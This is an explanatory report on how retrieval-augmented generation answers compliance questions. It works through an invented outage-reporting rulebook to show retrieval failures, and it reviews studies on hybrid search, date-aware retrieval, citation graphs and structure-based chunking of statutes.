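# Reliability of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Compliance Work

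## How a compliance question is answered from retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions from a chosen collection of documents. A search program fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites the passages. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words, searched these for each question, and gave a model the question along with the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their best RAG model matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best closed-book model, which answers from its training alone.

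Compliance staff use RAG to ask what a rulebook, a statute or a filing requires of their firm. Ontario Power Generation, a regulated electricity producer, built such a system for the thousands of pages of exhibits and testimony in its rate cases before the Ontario Energy Board. The company's engineers, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), argue in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* that a model retrained on the filings would become outdated as amendments and new filings arrived. With RAG, the documents can be updated without retraining the model. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that many financial institutions cannot send their questions to an outside provider for confidentiality reasons. They therefore run compact models on their own machines,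 and compact models have the least legal knowledge.

### An invented rulebook

The following provisions are invented. No regulator issued them, but real rulebooks have the same parts.

| Provision | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule 1.4 | "Small firm" means a firm with fewer than 50 employees. |
| Rule 7.2 | A firm must report a material outage to the regulator within 72 hours. |
| Rule 7.2 (superseded) | A firm must report a material outage to the regulator within 24 hours. |
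| Guidance on Rule 7.2 | The reporting period begins when the firm becomes aware of the outage. |
| Rule 7.5 | Rule 7.2 does not apply to a small firm. A small firm must report a material outage within five business days. |

A payment firm with 30 staff has five business days to report a material outage. Rule 1.4 classifies a firm of that size as small, and Rule 7.5 exempts small firms from Rule 7.2, which would otherwise set the deadline. The governing provision of a question is the rule that decides it, together with that rule's exceptions and definitions. Reaching the right answer here, and showing that it is right, requires both Rule 7.5 and Rule 1.4.

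### Building the index

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software extracts the text from the documents and divides it into chunks, which the system stores, searches and retrieves as single units. De Costa and colleagues used chunks of 500 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and labelled each with its exhibit and rate case year. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's document search service, gives a default of 800 tokens, with each chunk repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before, so almost every sentence appears in two chunks. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) describes a system that keeps each of 953 statutory articles whole.

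The invented rulebook would fit into a single 800-token chunk, which would remove the difficulty. In a real rulebook, the definitions fill their own chapter, perhaps a hundred pages before the reporting rules, so Rule 1.4 and Rule 7.5 end up in different chunks.

A separate model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The system stores the embeddings in an index, usually alongside an ordinary word index. The Vietnamese system's embeddings have 1,024 numbers each.

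### Searching, merging and cutting

When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings are to the question's. This method, called dense retrieval, is good at finding relevant text that is worded differently from the question. OpenAI's guide compares the question "When did we go to the moon?" with three sentences. The sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but has the highest embedding similarity, 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words and has the lowest similarity, 28%.

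Lexical retrieval matches words, usually with a formula called BM25. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give it in this form, for a question q and a chunk d:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

The sum runs over the words t that the question and the chunk share. IDF(t) is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the collection, f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and |d| / avgdl is the chunk's length relative to the average. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. If k₁ is 1.2 and the chunk has average length, one occurrence of a word counts 1 and five occurrences count about 1.8, so repeating a word adds little to the chunk's score.

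On the outage question, lexical search does well with Rule 7.2, which contains "report", "material" and "outage", but badly with Rule 1.4. The question has "staff" where the rule has "employees", and the only substantial word they share is "firm", which carries almost no weight because it occurs nearly everywhere in the rulebook. Dense search has a better chance of connecting "staff" with "employees". But compliance questions often depend on exact identifiers such as rule numbers and defined terms, and Deußer and colleagues observe that dense search gives these too little weight. Hybrid retrieval therefore runs both searches and merges the results.

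Merging the dense and BM25 scores is awkward because they are on different scales. Deußer and colleagues divide each score by the highest that its search produced for that question, then add 0.8 of the dense score to 0.2 of the BM25 score. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, use only the ranks. A passage gets 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and the sum determines its position. A passage that both searches rank fifth gets 2/65, or 0.031, while one that a single search ranks first and the other misses gets 1/61, or 0.016. Favoring passages that both searches find generally helps, but it lowers the position of a definition that only dense search can find.

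Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that reorders the passages from the first search. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one passage together and scores the pair. It can therefore weigh the passage against this particular question, whereas a passage's embedding is the same for every question. It is much slower than comparing embeddings, so it scores only a shortlist of perhaps 50 passages.

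The system then keeps only the top k chunks. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps five, and OpenAI's file search tool keeps at most 20 by default. In Ontario, the top results totaled 15,000 to 25,000 tokens. A longer list is more likely to include the governing provision, but de Costa and colleagues found that answers can get worse as irrelevant text accumulates around the relevant facts.

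### Writing the answer

The retrieved context is the ordered set of passages selected for a question. The system places these passages in a prompt with the question and instructions, which typically tell the model to answer only from the passages and to cite the provision behind each statement. The model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing among possible continuations by their probability. Operators who want stable answers often set the temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most probable continuation. This removes deliberate randomness, but other sources of variation remain.

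The cut can remove useful passages without anyone noticing. Deußer and colleagues take the top ten passages, remove those that score below 0.7, and discard everything after any drop of more than 0.2 between neighbours in the ranking, though they always keep at least one passage. They do this because their measure of answer quality counts how many of the obligations in the context the answer covers, so weakly relevant passages lower the score. Suppose a system with this filter holds only the current text of the invented rulebook, and its search gives Rule 7.2 a score of 1.00, the guidance note 0.76 and Rule 7.5 a score of 0.74. Both lower scores clear the 0.7 threshold, but the drop from 1.00 to 0.76 removes those two passages, and the model receives only Rule 7.2.

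The system will then answer with something like "The firm must report the outage within 72 hours (Rule 7.2)." The rule is in force and the citation is accurate, so the user sees no sign of a problem, but the answer is wrong for a firm with 30 staff. This mistake does little harm, because the firm only reports sooner than it must. The opposite mistake is more serious. If a firm with 60 employees describes itself as small in its question, and the system finds Rule 7.5 without Rule 1.4, the firm takes five business days to file a report that was due in 72 hours.

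A fixed pipeline like this searches only once. De Costa and colleagues note that if the search misses a provision, the only remedy is to retrieve more chunks for every question. In agentic retrieval, the model decides what to look for, how many searches to make and when to stop. An agentic system that retrieved Rule 7.5 could then search for the definition of "small firm". Microsoft sells a more limited version, in which a model splits a complex question into several smaller ones and the system searches for all of them at once.

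### Measuring the search

Two measures of retrieval recur throughout the research. Recall@k is the share of questions for which the right passage is among the first k retrieved. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes, for each question, 1 divided by the rank of the first right passage, and averages the results. Three questions to the invented rulebook, with invented ranks, show the difference:

| Question | Right passage | Rank | Reciprocal rank |
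|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a firm with 200 staff have to report? | Rule 7.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Which firms count as small? | Rule 1.4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| How long does a firm with 30 staff have to report? | Rule 7.5 | 3 | 1/3 |

If the relevant passage ranks first for one question, second for another and third for a third, Recall@1 is one third, Recall@2 is two thirds and Recall@3 is 1. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61. Recall@k depends only on whether the passage is among the k passages given to the model, while MRR also depends on how close it is to the top.

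The perfect score overstates the system's performance because the last question also needs Rule 1.4. Counting that rule gives four pairs of questions and passages. If the search ranks it twelfth, Recall@3 and Recall@10 are both three quarters. MRR does not change because it counts only the first correct passage. Deußer and colleagues also count pairs. They used 3,733 pairs from 3,191 questions on the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre, and their best retriever reached a Recall@10 of 0.774. Such averages do not show how many questions had all the passages they needed.

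### What compliance work adds

The conditions of a rule are often spread across several provisions. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* has 231 question-and-answer pairs, of which 75 need more than one self-contained provision. Of those, 41 depend on an exception and 12 on a definition in another article. Definitions are easy to miss because the passage that uses a term seldom shows that the term has a special meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution contract under which the distributor must report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the contract limits to the names in one exhibit. When they ran retrieval over commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included the definition a question needed. The definition may even be in another document. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) includes a building-law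 question about whether openings stay within 1/30 of the floor area, but floor area is defined in a separate instrument. A model that gets only the first document should reply that it cannot answer.

Rules also change while their numbers stay the same. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% for 2018 and at 25% from 2022. Successive versions of an article often differ by a single figure, so their embeddings are almost identical and similarity search can barely tell them apart (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, 2026). The two versions of the invented Rule 7.2 differ in this way. If an index holds every consolidated edition of a law, unamended provisions recur in each edition, and the copies can crowd other provisions out of the top k (*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, 2026). Deleting old text helps once the deletion takes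 effect, but OpenAI warns that search results may include a removed file for a short period.

The answer must also show its source. A compliance officer cannot act on "five business days" without knowing which rule grants them and what status the text has. The Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, prints a date and a letter beside each provision, R for a rule and G for guidance. A system that loses these marks when it splits the text may cite guidance as if it were binding.

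Someone may also check the answer long afterwards. One FCA rule requires most of the firms it covers to keep orderly records, sufficient for the regulator to monitor their compliance. In the United States, FINRA, which supervises brokers, describes monitoring of generative AI that includes logging prompts and outputs and recording the model version, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. A prompt log preserves the retrieved passages only if the firm logs the whole prompt, not just the employee's question. Without those passages, an auditor can see that the system answered "72 hours" but not whether the model was given Rule 7.5.

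"Is it reliable?" therefore covers five separate questions, which the outage example makes concrete:

- **Found.** Did the search retrieve Rules 7.5 and 1.4, in the versions now in force?
- **Ordered.** Would the answer change if the same passages stood in a different sequence?
- **Cited.** Does the cited rule support the statement, and did the model use it in getting there?
- **Repeated.** Would the same question next month bring back the same passages and the same answer?
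- **Right.** Is five business days what the rulebook gives this firm?

Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. The 72-hour answer is correctly cited but wrong. Lewis and colleagues found correct answers that no retrieved passage could support. On Natural Questions, their model answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Getting the same answer repeatedly does not show that it is right either. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, 761 questions about invented vocabularies without giving it the definitions it needed, and it got 229 wrong. They then asked each question ten more times with the randomness turned up. On 93 of the 229, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

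## Finding the provision that applies

A search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, but whether a provision applies depends on the firm's size and business, the date of the event, and definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the rulebook. Resemblance is often a good guide, since the rule that decides a question about outages is usually about outages, but it works poorly when several provisions cover outages and only one binds the firm asking.

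The invented rulebook is such a case. The table below breaks down the scores assumed earlier for the question "How long does a firm with 30 staff have to report a material outage?", with the two searches merged by the formula of Deußer and colleagues:

score = α × dense / max(dense) + (1 − α) × BM25 / max(BM25), with α = 0.8

| Provision | Search words it contains | BM25 / max | Dense / max | Score |
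|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 7.2 | report, material, outage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guidance on Rule 7.2 | reporting, outage | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Rule 7.5 | report, material, outage | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rule 1.4 | none | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The dense figures are invented. The BM25 figures are calculated from the wording of the four provisions, with k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75. The calculation assumes that the search treats "reporting" as "report", counts the three search words as equally rare and gives no weight to words as common as "firm".

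Rule 7.5 contains the same three words as Rule 7.2, but BM25 scores it lower because it is longer, at 21 words against 13. The extra length is partly because an exemption has to name the rule it displaces. In the dense search, the guidance note ranks above Rule 7.5 because the whole note is about the reporting period, which is the subject of "how long", while half of Rule 7.5 is about who is exempt from what. The case depends on the word "small", which matches nothing in a question that mentions 30 staff. Rule 1.4, the definition, ranks last.

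These scores reflect subject matter reasonably well, since Rule 7.2 is the provision most nearly about a firm reporting an outage. Rule 7.5 legally prevails over it because 30 is less than 50 and an exemption overrides the rule it refers to, but neither fact is a matter of textual similarity. Deußer and colleagues describe the same difficulty in real rulebooks, where provisions in different chapters often have nearly identical wording but differ in scope or exemptions.

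### Questions from the Abu Dhabi rulebooks

*RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses ObliQA, a set of 27,869 questions on the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, to test how far better training can reduce the problem. The researchers built the set from 40 documents of 30 to 100 pages each. They kept the passages that state obligations and had GPT-4 write questions that those passages answer. About 21,000 questions rest on a single passage. For the others, they sorted related rules under 69 topics, drew a few rules at random from a topic and had GPT-4 write a question that a compliance officer might ask the regulator about them. They then used a small model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to filter out passages that did not fit their question.

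Experts from the Abu Dhabi authority reviewed 991 of the questions and said they would expect to receive all of them. Of the 1,847 passages attached to those questions, they judged 87% relevant and another 9% relevant but not a direct answer to the question.

The way the test questions were written makes the search easier than it would be in practice. Chasandras (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation on Regulatory Documents*, includes a question about the procedures that a "Third Party Provider" must establish and maintain for major operational and security incidents. The passage that answers it requires the provider to "establish and maintain effective incident management procedures" for "major operational and security incidents". GPT-4 wrote the question from this passage and reused its vocabulary. A compliance officer dealing with a failed payment system would be searching without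 having seen the passage, and may describe the problem in different words.

Deußer and colleagues found a second weakness. The published training, validation and test sets contain different questions but draw on the same documents, so a retriever could train on the passage that answers a test question. They pooled the data and split it again by document, with 32 documents for training, six for validation and two for testing. They lost 989 question-passage pairs whose passages fell in more than one set. A check for remaining overlap found 139 pairs of similar questions, but when inspected these concerned separate obligations in similar language. Scores on the new split are not comparable with earlier published ones. The new split also has a larger share of single-passage questions, so it contains fewer questions that resemble the outage case.

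### Training a retriever in stages

The retriever starts as LegalBERT, a compact language model trained on legal text. Deußer and colleagues tested it after each change by searching all 13,705 passages for every question in the validation set. The table also gives results for three retrievers that they did not train.

| Retriever | Recall@10 | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT alone | 0.256 | 0.158 |
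| with entailment tuning | 0.495 | 0.322 |
| with contrastive tuning as well | 0.732 | 0.518 |
| with BM25 fused in | 0.774 | 0.594 |
| BM25 alone | 0.678 | 0.504 |
| BGE-M3, a general embedding model | 0.711 | 0.544 |
| E5-large-v2, a general embedding model | 0.758 | 0.595 |

LegalBERT initially retrieves poorly because its training consisted of filling in missing words. That taught it legal vocabulary but did not teach it to place a question near its answer. Entailment tuning turns each training question into a statement and joins it to the right passage in the form "this passage entails that statement". It then hides 80% of the statement's words and trains the model to restore them. So much is hidden that the model has to work out the missing words from the passage.

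Contrastive tuning works on the embeddings directly. The model receives 16 questions with their 16 passages, and training minimizes this loss for each question q with its own passage p⁺:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, pⱼ) / τ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the sum runs over all 16 passages. The loss falls as the question moves closer to its own passage and away from the other 15. Those 15 are simply the others in the batch, so most are easy to tell apart from the correct passage. Deußer and colleagues also tried training against chosen near-misses, but Recall@10 fell. In ObliQA, a passage close to the labelled one is often a second valid answer, so training the model to push it away does harm. Their reasoning is sound for this dataset, but it leaves the retriever with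 no specific training in separating a rule from its exemption.

Fusing dense search with BM25 raises Recall@10 by only 0.042, but it raises MRR from 0.518 to 0.594. BM25 mostly moves up passages that the dense search had already found but ranked too low.

BM25, a formula with no training on the subject, beats LegalBERT until contrastive tuning is complete. The finished system leads E5-large-v2 by only 0.016, or about 60 of the 3,733 question-passage pairs, and its MRR is no better. Deußer and colleagues also chose the length of contrastive training by Recall@10 on the same validation questions, which slightly favors their own system. Their system's main advantage is that its embedding model is about a third the size of E5's, which matters to a bank that must run it on its own hardware.

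With a Recall@10 of 0.774, the labelled passage is missing from the first ten results in 23% of the pairs, about 844. If each miss belongs to a different question, 26% of the questions lack at least one passage. A better prompt or language model cannot fix this, because the model that writes the answer never receives the missing text.

The 23% is only a rough guide to the failure rate in use. Some of the misses are harmless, because the retriever found another passage that answers the question equally well or because the labelled passage was a poor choice. But most of what the dataset leaves out would raise the rate, such as questions that describe a firm's situation in its own words, old versions of the same rule, and answers that depend on a definition the question does not mention. Retrieval also depends heavily on how closely the question resembles its source. The same method reaches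 0.923 on questions that name the Australian court decision they concern.

### When the answer is in another instrument

Legislatures often put the principle in an act and leave the figures to lower-ranking rules. Korean fire-safety law, for example, consists of an act, an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and a technical standard. A question about sprinklers tends to use the same words as the act, but the number of meters or liters is in the technical standard, which may share hardly any words with the question. A chain of citations links the act to the standard.

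*Beyond Case Law* tests retrieval on this body of law. Its collection contains 131 statutes and regulations, divided into 4,467 provisions, and a graph of the citations between provisions. Most citations came from hyperlinks on the government's legal website, and a program found unlinked references such as "the preceding Article". The 876 test questions came from members of the public, who sent them to the National Fire Agency through a petition portal. The agency's officials cite the relevant law in their replies, and the researchers matched those citations to provisions by hand.

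One petitioner had a second floor of 1,015 square meters with an open corridor along one side, and asked whether the corridor counts toward the floor area used to decide if the floor is "windowless", which would require more equipment, including sprinklers. The fire-safety decree contains the test mentioned earlier, whether the openings stay within 1/30 of the floor area. The decree under the Building Act defines floor area as the area enclosed by the centerlines of the walls. A search on the petitioner's words easily finds the fire-safety decree, but the provision that settles the question is about measuring buildings and does not mention fire.

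Real questions proved much harder to match than ObliQA's. BGE-M3's Recall@10 is 0.711 on the Abu Dhabi rules but only 0.538 here, although the collection is a third as large. BM25 drops from 0.678 to 0.234. The language, the segmentation and the exact way of counting also differ, so the questions alone do not explain the gap. But petitioners do not write in statutory language, which most affects a formula that counts shared words, as BM25 does. Merging BM25 with the dense search, which helped on the Abu Dhabi rules, lowered BGE-M3's recall here to 0.498.

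The researchers then used the citation graph to rerank. The 15 best results of the dense search each pass part of their score to the provisions they cite. The system reduces the contribution of a provision that cites many others, and also the bonus of a provision that many others cite, so that a general opening article does not rise on every question. If S is a provision's similarity score and B its bonus from citations, the new score is

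S + 0.3 × B × (1 − S)

The last factor gives a larger increase to provisions that the dense search ranked low. With a bonus of 0.5, a provision at 0.40 rises to 0.49, while one at 0.80 rises only to 0.83.

Adding the citation graph raised Recall@10 from 0.487 to 0.533 for the weaker of two embedding models and from 0.538 to 0.547 for BGE-M3. Training BGE-M3 on fire-safety questions raised recall without the graph to 0.573, and the graph added another 0.011. The paper describes the improvement from the graph as substantial, but that is true only of the weaker model. Citations do lead to provisions that text similarity misses. Following one citation from the first results reached a correct provision at a rate of 0.156, against 0.041 for following a link between similar texts. Most citations followed this way still did not lead to a correct provision.

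A missing provision matters less if the model detects that it is missing. To test whether models do this, the researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of provisions in which one delegates a detail to the other. They discarded 1,076 questions that a reader could answer from the delegating provision alone and kept 3,395. Each model answered with no documents, with both provisions, and with only the delegating provision. With only the delegating provision, the correct option was that the question cannot be answered, and the researchers instructed the model to pick that option when the text was insufficient.

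| Model | No documents: right | Both provisions: right | First provision only: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |

When half of the law was withheld, the best model still gave a specific answer to more than a quarter of the questions, and the worst to 57%. Some of those answers were probably right, because the models often chose correctly with no documents at all. They were still unsafe, because nothing in the retrieved text supported them and the user could not tell remembered answers from guesses. Training the two Qwen models further on legal text made them more accurate when they had both provisions, but less willing to decline when one was missing. Firms that hope to fix a weak system by training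 it on their own rules may face the same trade-off. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may decline more reliably. A firm can check this by removing the decisive provision from its own test questions and counting how often the system answers anyway.

### What a similarity score leaves out

The Korean researchers also had to deal with outdated law. A 2022 reform split the national fire-safety code into two new codes, but commercial search engines often still ranked pages with the old code first because they had accumulated years of clicks. The researchers avoided the problem by freezing their collection as of April 30, 2025, which a working compliance system cannot do.

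*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* develops the general objection using the Brazilian constitution, and part of the objection concerns structure. Article 150 contains an item that reads, in essence, "religious entities and temples of any cult". The item closely matches a question about whether churches pay tax, but it only names a class of bodies. The prohibition on taxing them is in the article's opening clause and an intermediate item. The item naming them depends on the opening clause, but the opening clause does not depend on that item. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is symmetric, so it cannot show which text governs the other.

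Searching by text similarity can retrieve the wrong version of a law. Article 6 of Brazil's constitution lists social rights, and an amendment added housing in 2000. If someone asks whether the constitution recognized a right to housing in 1999, the current text matches the question closely but gives the wrong answer. The version in force in 1999 is a slightly worse match because it doesn't mention housing. Better embeddings would, if anything, widen that gap. A rule can also have several relevant dates, since it may be published on one day, take effect months later and apply to events before either date.

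Sometimes the law changes without any change to its text, and comparing versions of the text will not reveal this. The Brazilian constitution's clause on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the clause did not prevent imprisonment after a second-instance conviction, reversed itself in 2009, reversed again in 2016 and returned to the 2009 position in 2019.

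*Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) proposes that legal retrieval should treat validity, structure and origin as constraints on what the search may return, and use similarity only to choose among the provisions that qualify. The core of its argument needs no experiments, because a similarity score computed from two texts cannot take account of a date that appears in neither. Experiments would be needed to show how often this leads to wrong answers and whether the proposed remedy works, but the paper contains none.

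### Filtering by date

Most document indexes can store extra fields with each passage, so a system can record when each version of a provision came into force and lapsed, and search only the versions valid on a given day. Cymbler and colleagues tested this on French tax law with 32,436 versions of articles and 209 questions, each tied to a date. Eleven language models averaged 3.0% accuracy when answering from memory, 2.7% with an index of current law, and 98.3% with an index of all versions and a separate step that picked the one in force on the question's date.

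The low figures partly result from the experiment's design. The researchers removed every question that any of the models could answer from memory and nearly every question whose answer still stood in the current text, so an index of current law was bound to fail. The 98.3% figure is more informative, but it also reflects favorable conditions, since every question includes a date and 84% include the article number. The experiment also did not include a search over all the versions without the date step, which would have tested the theoretical objection most directly.

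Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to write 312 questions on six German statutes for *Asking For An Old Friend*, and legal experts approved each one. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one is available. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful from August 24 of that year. The question contains no request for historical law, so the system has to infer from the date of the stop which version applies.

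Their system extracts the date with a simple text pattern, discards versions not in force on that date, asks the model which statute is relevant, and retrieves the six closest matches from what remains. The table gives the share of answers whose legal conclusion received full marks from a grading model. On a sample, the grading model's scores agreed well with a human expert's.

| Model and type of question | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
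|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law amended after training | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law amended after training | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older version governs | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version governs | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, older version governs | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

Removing the date filter on a subset of the questions caused what the researchers call a substantial drop in accuracy. Letting the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents worked about as well as embedding search, which suggests that the date mattered more than the method of search. Web search did markedly worse on older cases than on recent ones. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so a model can guess correctly. Even with filtered retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning was fully correct in only about half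 of its answers, and it was fully correct in none when the model answered from memory.

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) also reports a gain from a store of statutes indexed by date. A search agent with the store scored 96.73 out of 100 for reproducing the text of statutes, while systems without such a store scored below 63.30. The score measures only recitation, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of the dates from that of having the official text.

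A date filter can return the wrong version of a rule if it uses the wrong date. Suppose the invented Rule 7.2 changed from 24 to 72 hours on January 1, and on January 5 a firm asks about an outage on December 30. A filter set to the day of the question returns the 72-hour version and excludes the 24-hour version, which probably governs. For some rules, the version depends on a date other than that of the question or the event. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 keep the old graduation requirements, so answering a question in 2026 may require the enrollment date, which the student may not have mentioned.

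Their own method lowers the rank of out-of-date passages instead of filtering them out. The system first searches by similarity, then reranks the candidates by a weighted sum of similarity and fit in time. A passage loses no points if the date in the question falls within its period of validity, and loses more the further the date is from that period. The weight on time rises when the question contains an explicit date. On 12,000 machine-written Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, this improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%. Reranking cannot recover a version that the first search missed, and an expired passage can still rank first if it matches the question very closely. For compliance work, a strict filter seems the better default when the date of the event is certain, and a system that would otherwise have to guess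 the date should ask for it.

### Following citations and other links

The reply to the objection about structure is to store the links between provisions and follow them. The Korean experiment is the best test of this among the work described here, and it found small gains with a good retriever. Agarwal, Jomraj and colleagues (2025), in *RAGulating Compliance*, used United States federal regulations to build a different kind of graph. A language model extracted short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as that the Food and Drug Administration requires a submission within 15 days. The system searches these statements and then fetches the sections they came from.

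Average answer accuracy was 4.73 out of 5 with the statements and 4.71 without them, a negligible difference. The share of retrieved sections that matched the right ones rose from 0.17 to 0.29 under the strictest definition of a match, but fell under two looser ones. These figures are hard to interpret, because any section that passes a strict test should also pass a looser one, yet the reported overlap is lower at the loosest setting than at the strictest. The study is weak evidence for or against graphs of this kind. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* also objects to them in principle, arguing that a graph inferred by a language model groups provisions by topic, whereas the links that carry legal force are the ones the legislature wrote.

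Following citations can still miss a provision that applies. In the invented rulebook, Rule 7.5 cites Rule 7.2, but Rule 7.2 does not mention the exemption in Rule 7.5. A system that starts from Rule 7.2 and follows only the citations it contains, as the Korean method does, will miss Rule 7.5. It also has to look up which provisions cite Rule 7.2. Rule 1.4 is harder to find because neither it nor Rule 7.5 cites the other. Their only link is the phrase "small firm", which a system can follow only if someone has recorded it as a defined term.

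## How documents are divided, and what their structure adds

A provision can also become hard to find before anyone searches, when the software divides the rulebook into chunks. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, wherever that falls. Suppose it cuts Rule 7.5 of the invented rulebook after the words "A small firm must". The next chunk begins "report a material outage within five business days" and continues into the following rule. That chunk closely matches a question about outage deadlines, but without the words "A small firm must", it reads like an instruction to every firm. A firm with 200 staff could get an answer of five business days when its real deadline is 72 hours.

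Overlapping chunks, like those in OpenAI's default, usually leave one copy of the sentence whole. But the search may rank the incomplete copy higher, and overlap does not help when the condition is several chunks away. *NitiBench* (2025), a test of question answering on Thai law, includes a section of a decree on digital assets that presumes certain people have inside information if they trade tokens in an unusual way. The section then lists these people in five numbered items, which cover large holders, directors and various relatives. A chunk that starts at the fourth item lists siblings but leaves out the rule that applies to them.

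Letting a language model choose where to divide a document does not reliably solve this. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) tested a method in which a model reads the text and decides where each chunk should end. In Section 112 of the German Civil Code, the model separated a rule from the exception in the next sentence. The rule gives a minor who runs a business with the family court's approval full capacity to make the contracts the business requires. The exception covers transactions for which the minor's representative needs the court's approval.

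### Three uses of structure

Statutes and rulebooks have numbered divisions, and drafters usually put a condition and its consequence in the same division. A system can therefore usually keep the two together by splitting the text only between divisions. It can also prefix each chunk with its place in the document, or add the text of the provisions the chunk cites. The table shows what the index would store for Rule 7.5.

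| Method | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size cut | "… A small firm must" in one chunk, "report a material outage within five business days. …" in the next |
| Section boundaries | The whole of Rule 7.5 and nothing else |
| Place prefix added | "Rulebook > Chapter 7, Incidents > Rule 7.5", then the rule |
| Cited text added | The same, then "Rule 7.2: A firm must report a material outage to the regulator within 72 hours." |

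The prefix gives the chunk its own number. Without it, a search for "Rule 7.5" may return provisions that cite the rule ahead of the rule itself. The copied text adds the deadline that the exemption displaces. None of these methods adds Rule 1.4, which Rule 7.5 does not cite.

### StrucChunk on the Indian codes

*StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) combines all three methods. Its program reads a statute's PDF, detects its chapters, sections and citations, and makes each section one chunk. The nominal limit is 512 tokens, but the program keeps sections of up to 768 tokens whole and splits longer ones at the ends of paragraphs or sentences. Each chunk starts with a prefix such as "CrPC 1973 > Chapter XII > Section 167" and ends with 200-character summaries of up to three provisions that the section cites. The system then runs dense and BM25 searches and merges their results by reciprocal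 rank.

The researchers compared this with recursive splitting, a common method that breaks text at paragraphs and sentences where possible, without regard to section numbers. They used India's codes of criminal and civil procedure, with 501 questions on each. The table gives Recall@5, where a chunk counts as correct if it is labeled with a correct section.

| Chunks | Criminal, dense | Criminal, hybrid | Civil, dense | Civil, hybrid |
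|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.120 | 0.158 |
| StrucChunk | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.198 | 0.259 |

With hybrid search, StrucChunk raised recall from 0.557 to 0.804 on criminal procedure and from 0.158 to 0.259 on civil procedure. Singh and colleagues tested each chunking method with each search method to separate their effects. Compared with recursive chunks and dense search, the full system raised recall by 0.283 on criminal procedure and 0.140 on civil procedure. They attribute 0.248 (88%) of the first gain and 0.102 (73%) of the second to chunking.

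These shares assume that hybrid search is added before the new chunks. In the opposite order, chunking accounts for 99% of the gain on the criminal code but only 56% on the civil code. Chunking clearly matters most for the criminal code, while on the civil code hybrid search contributes between a quarter and nearly half of the gain, depending on the order.

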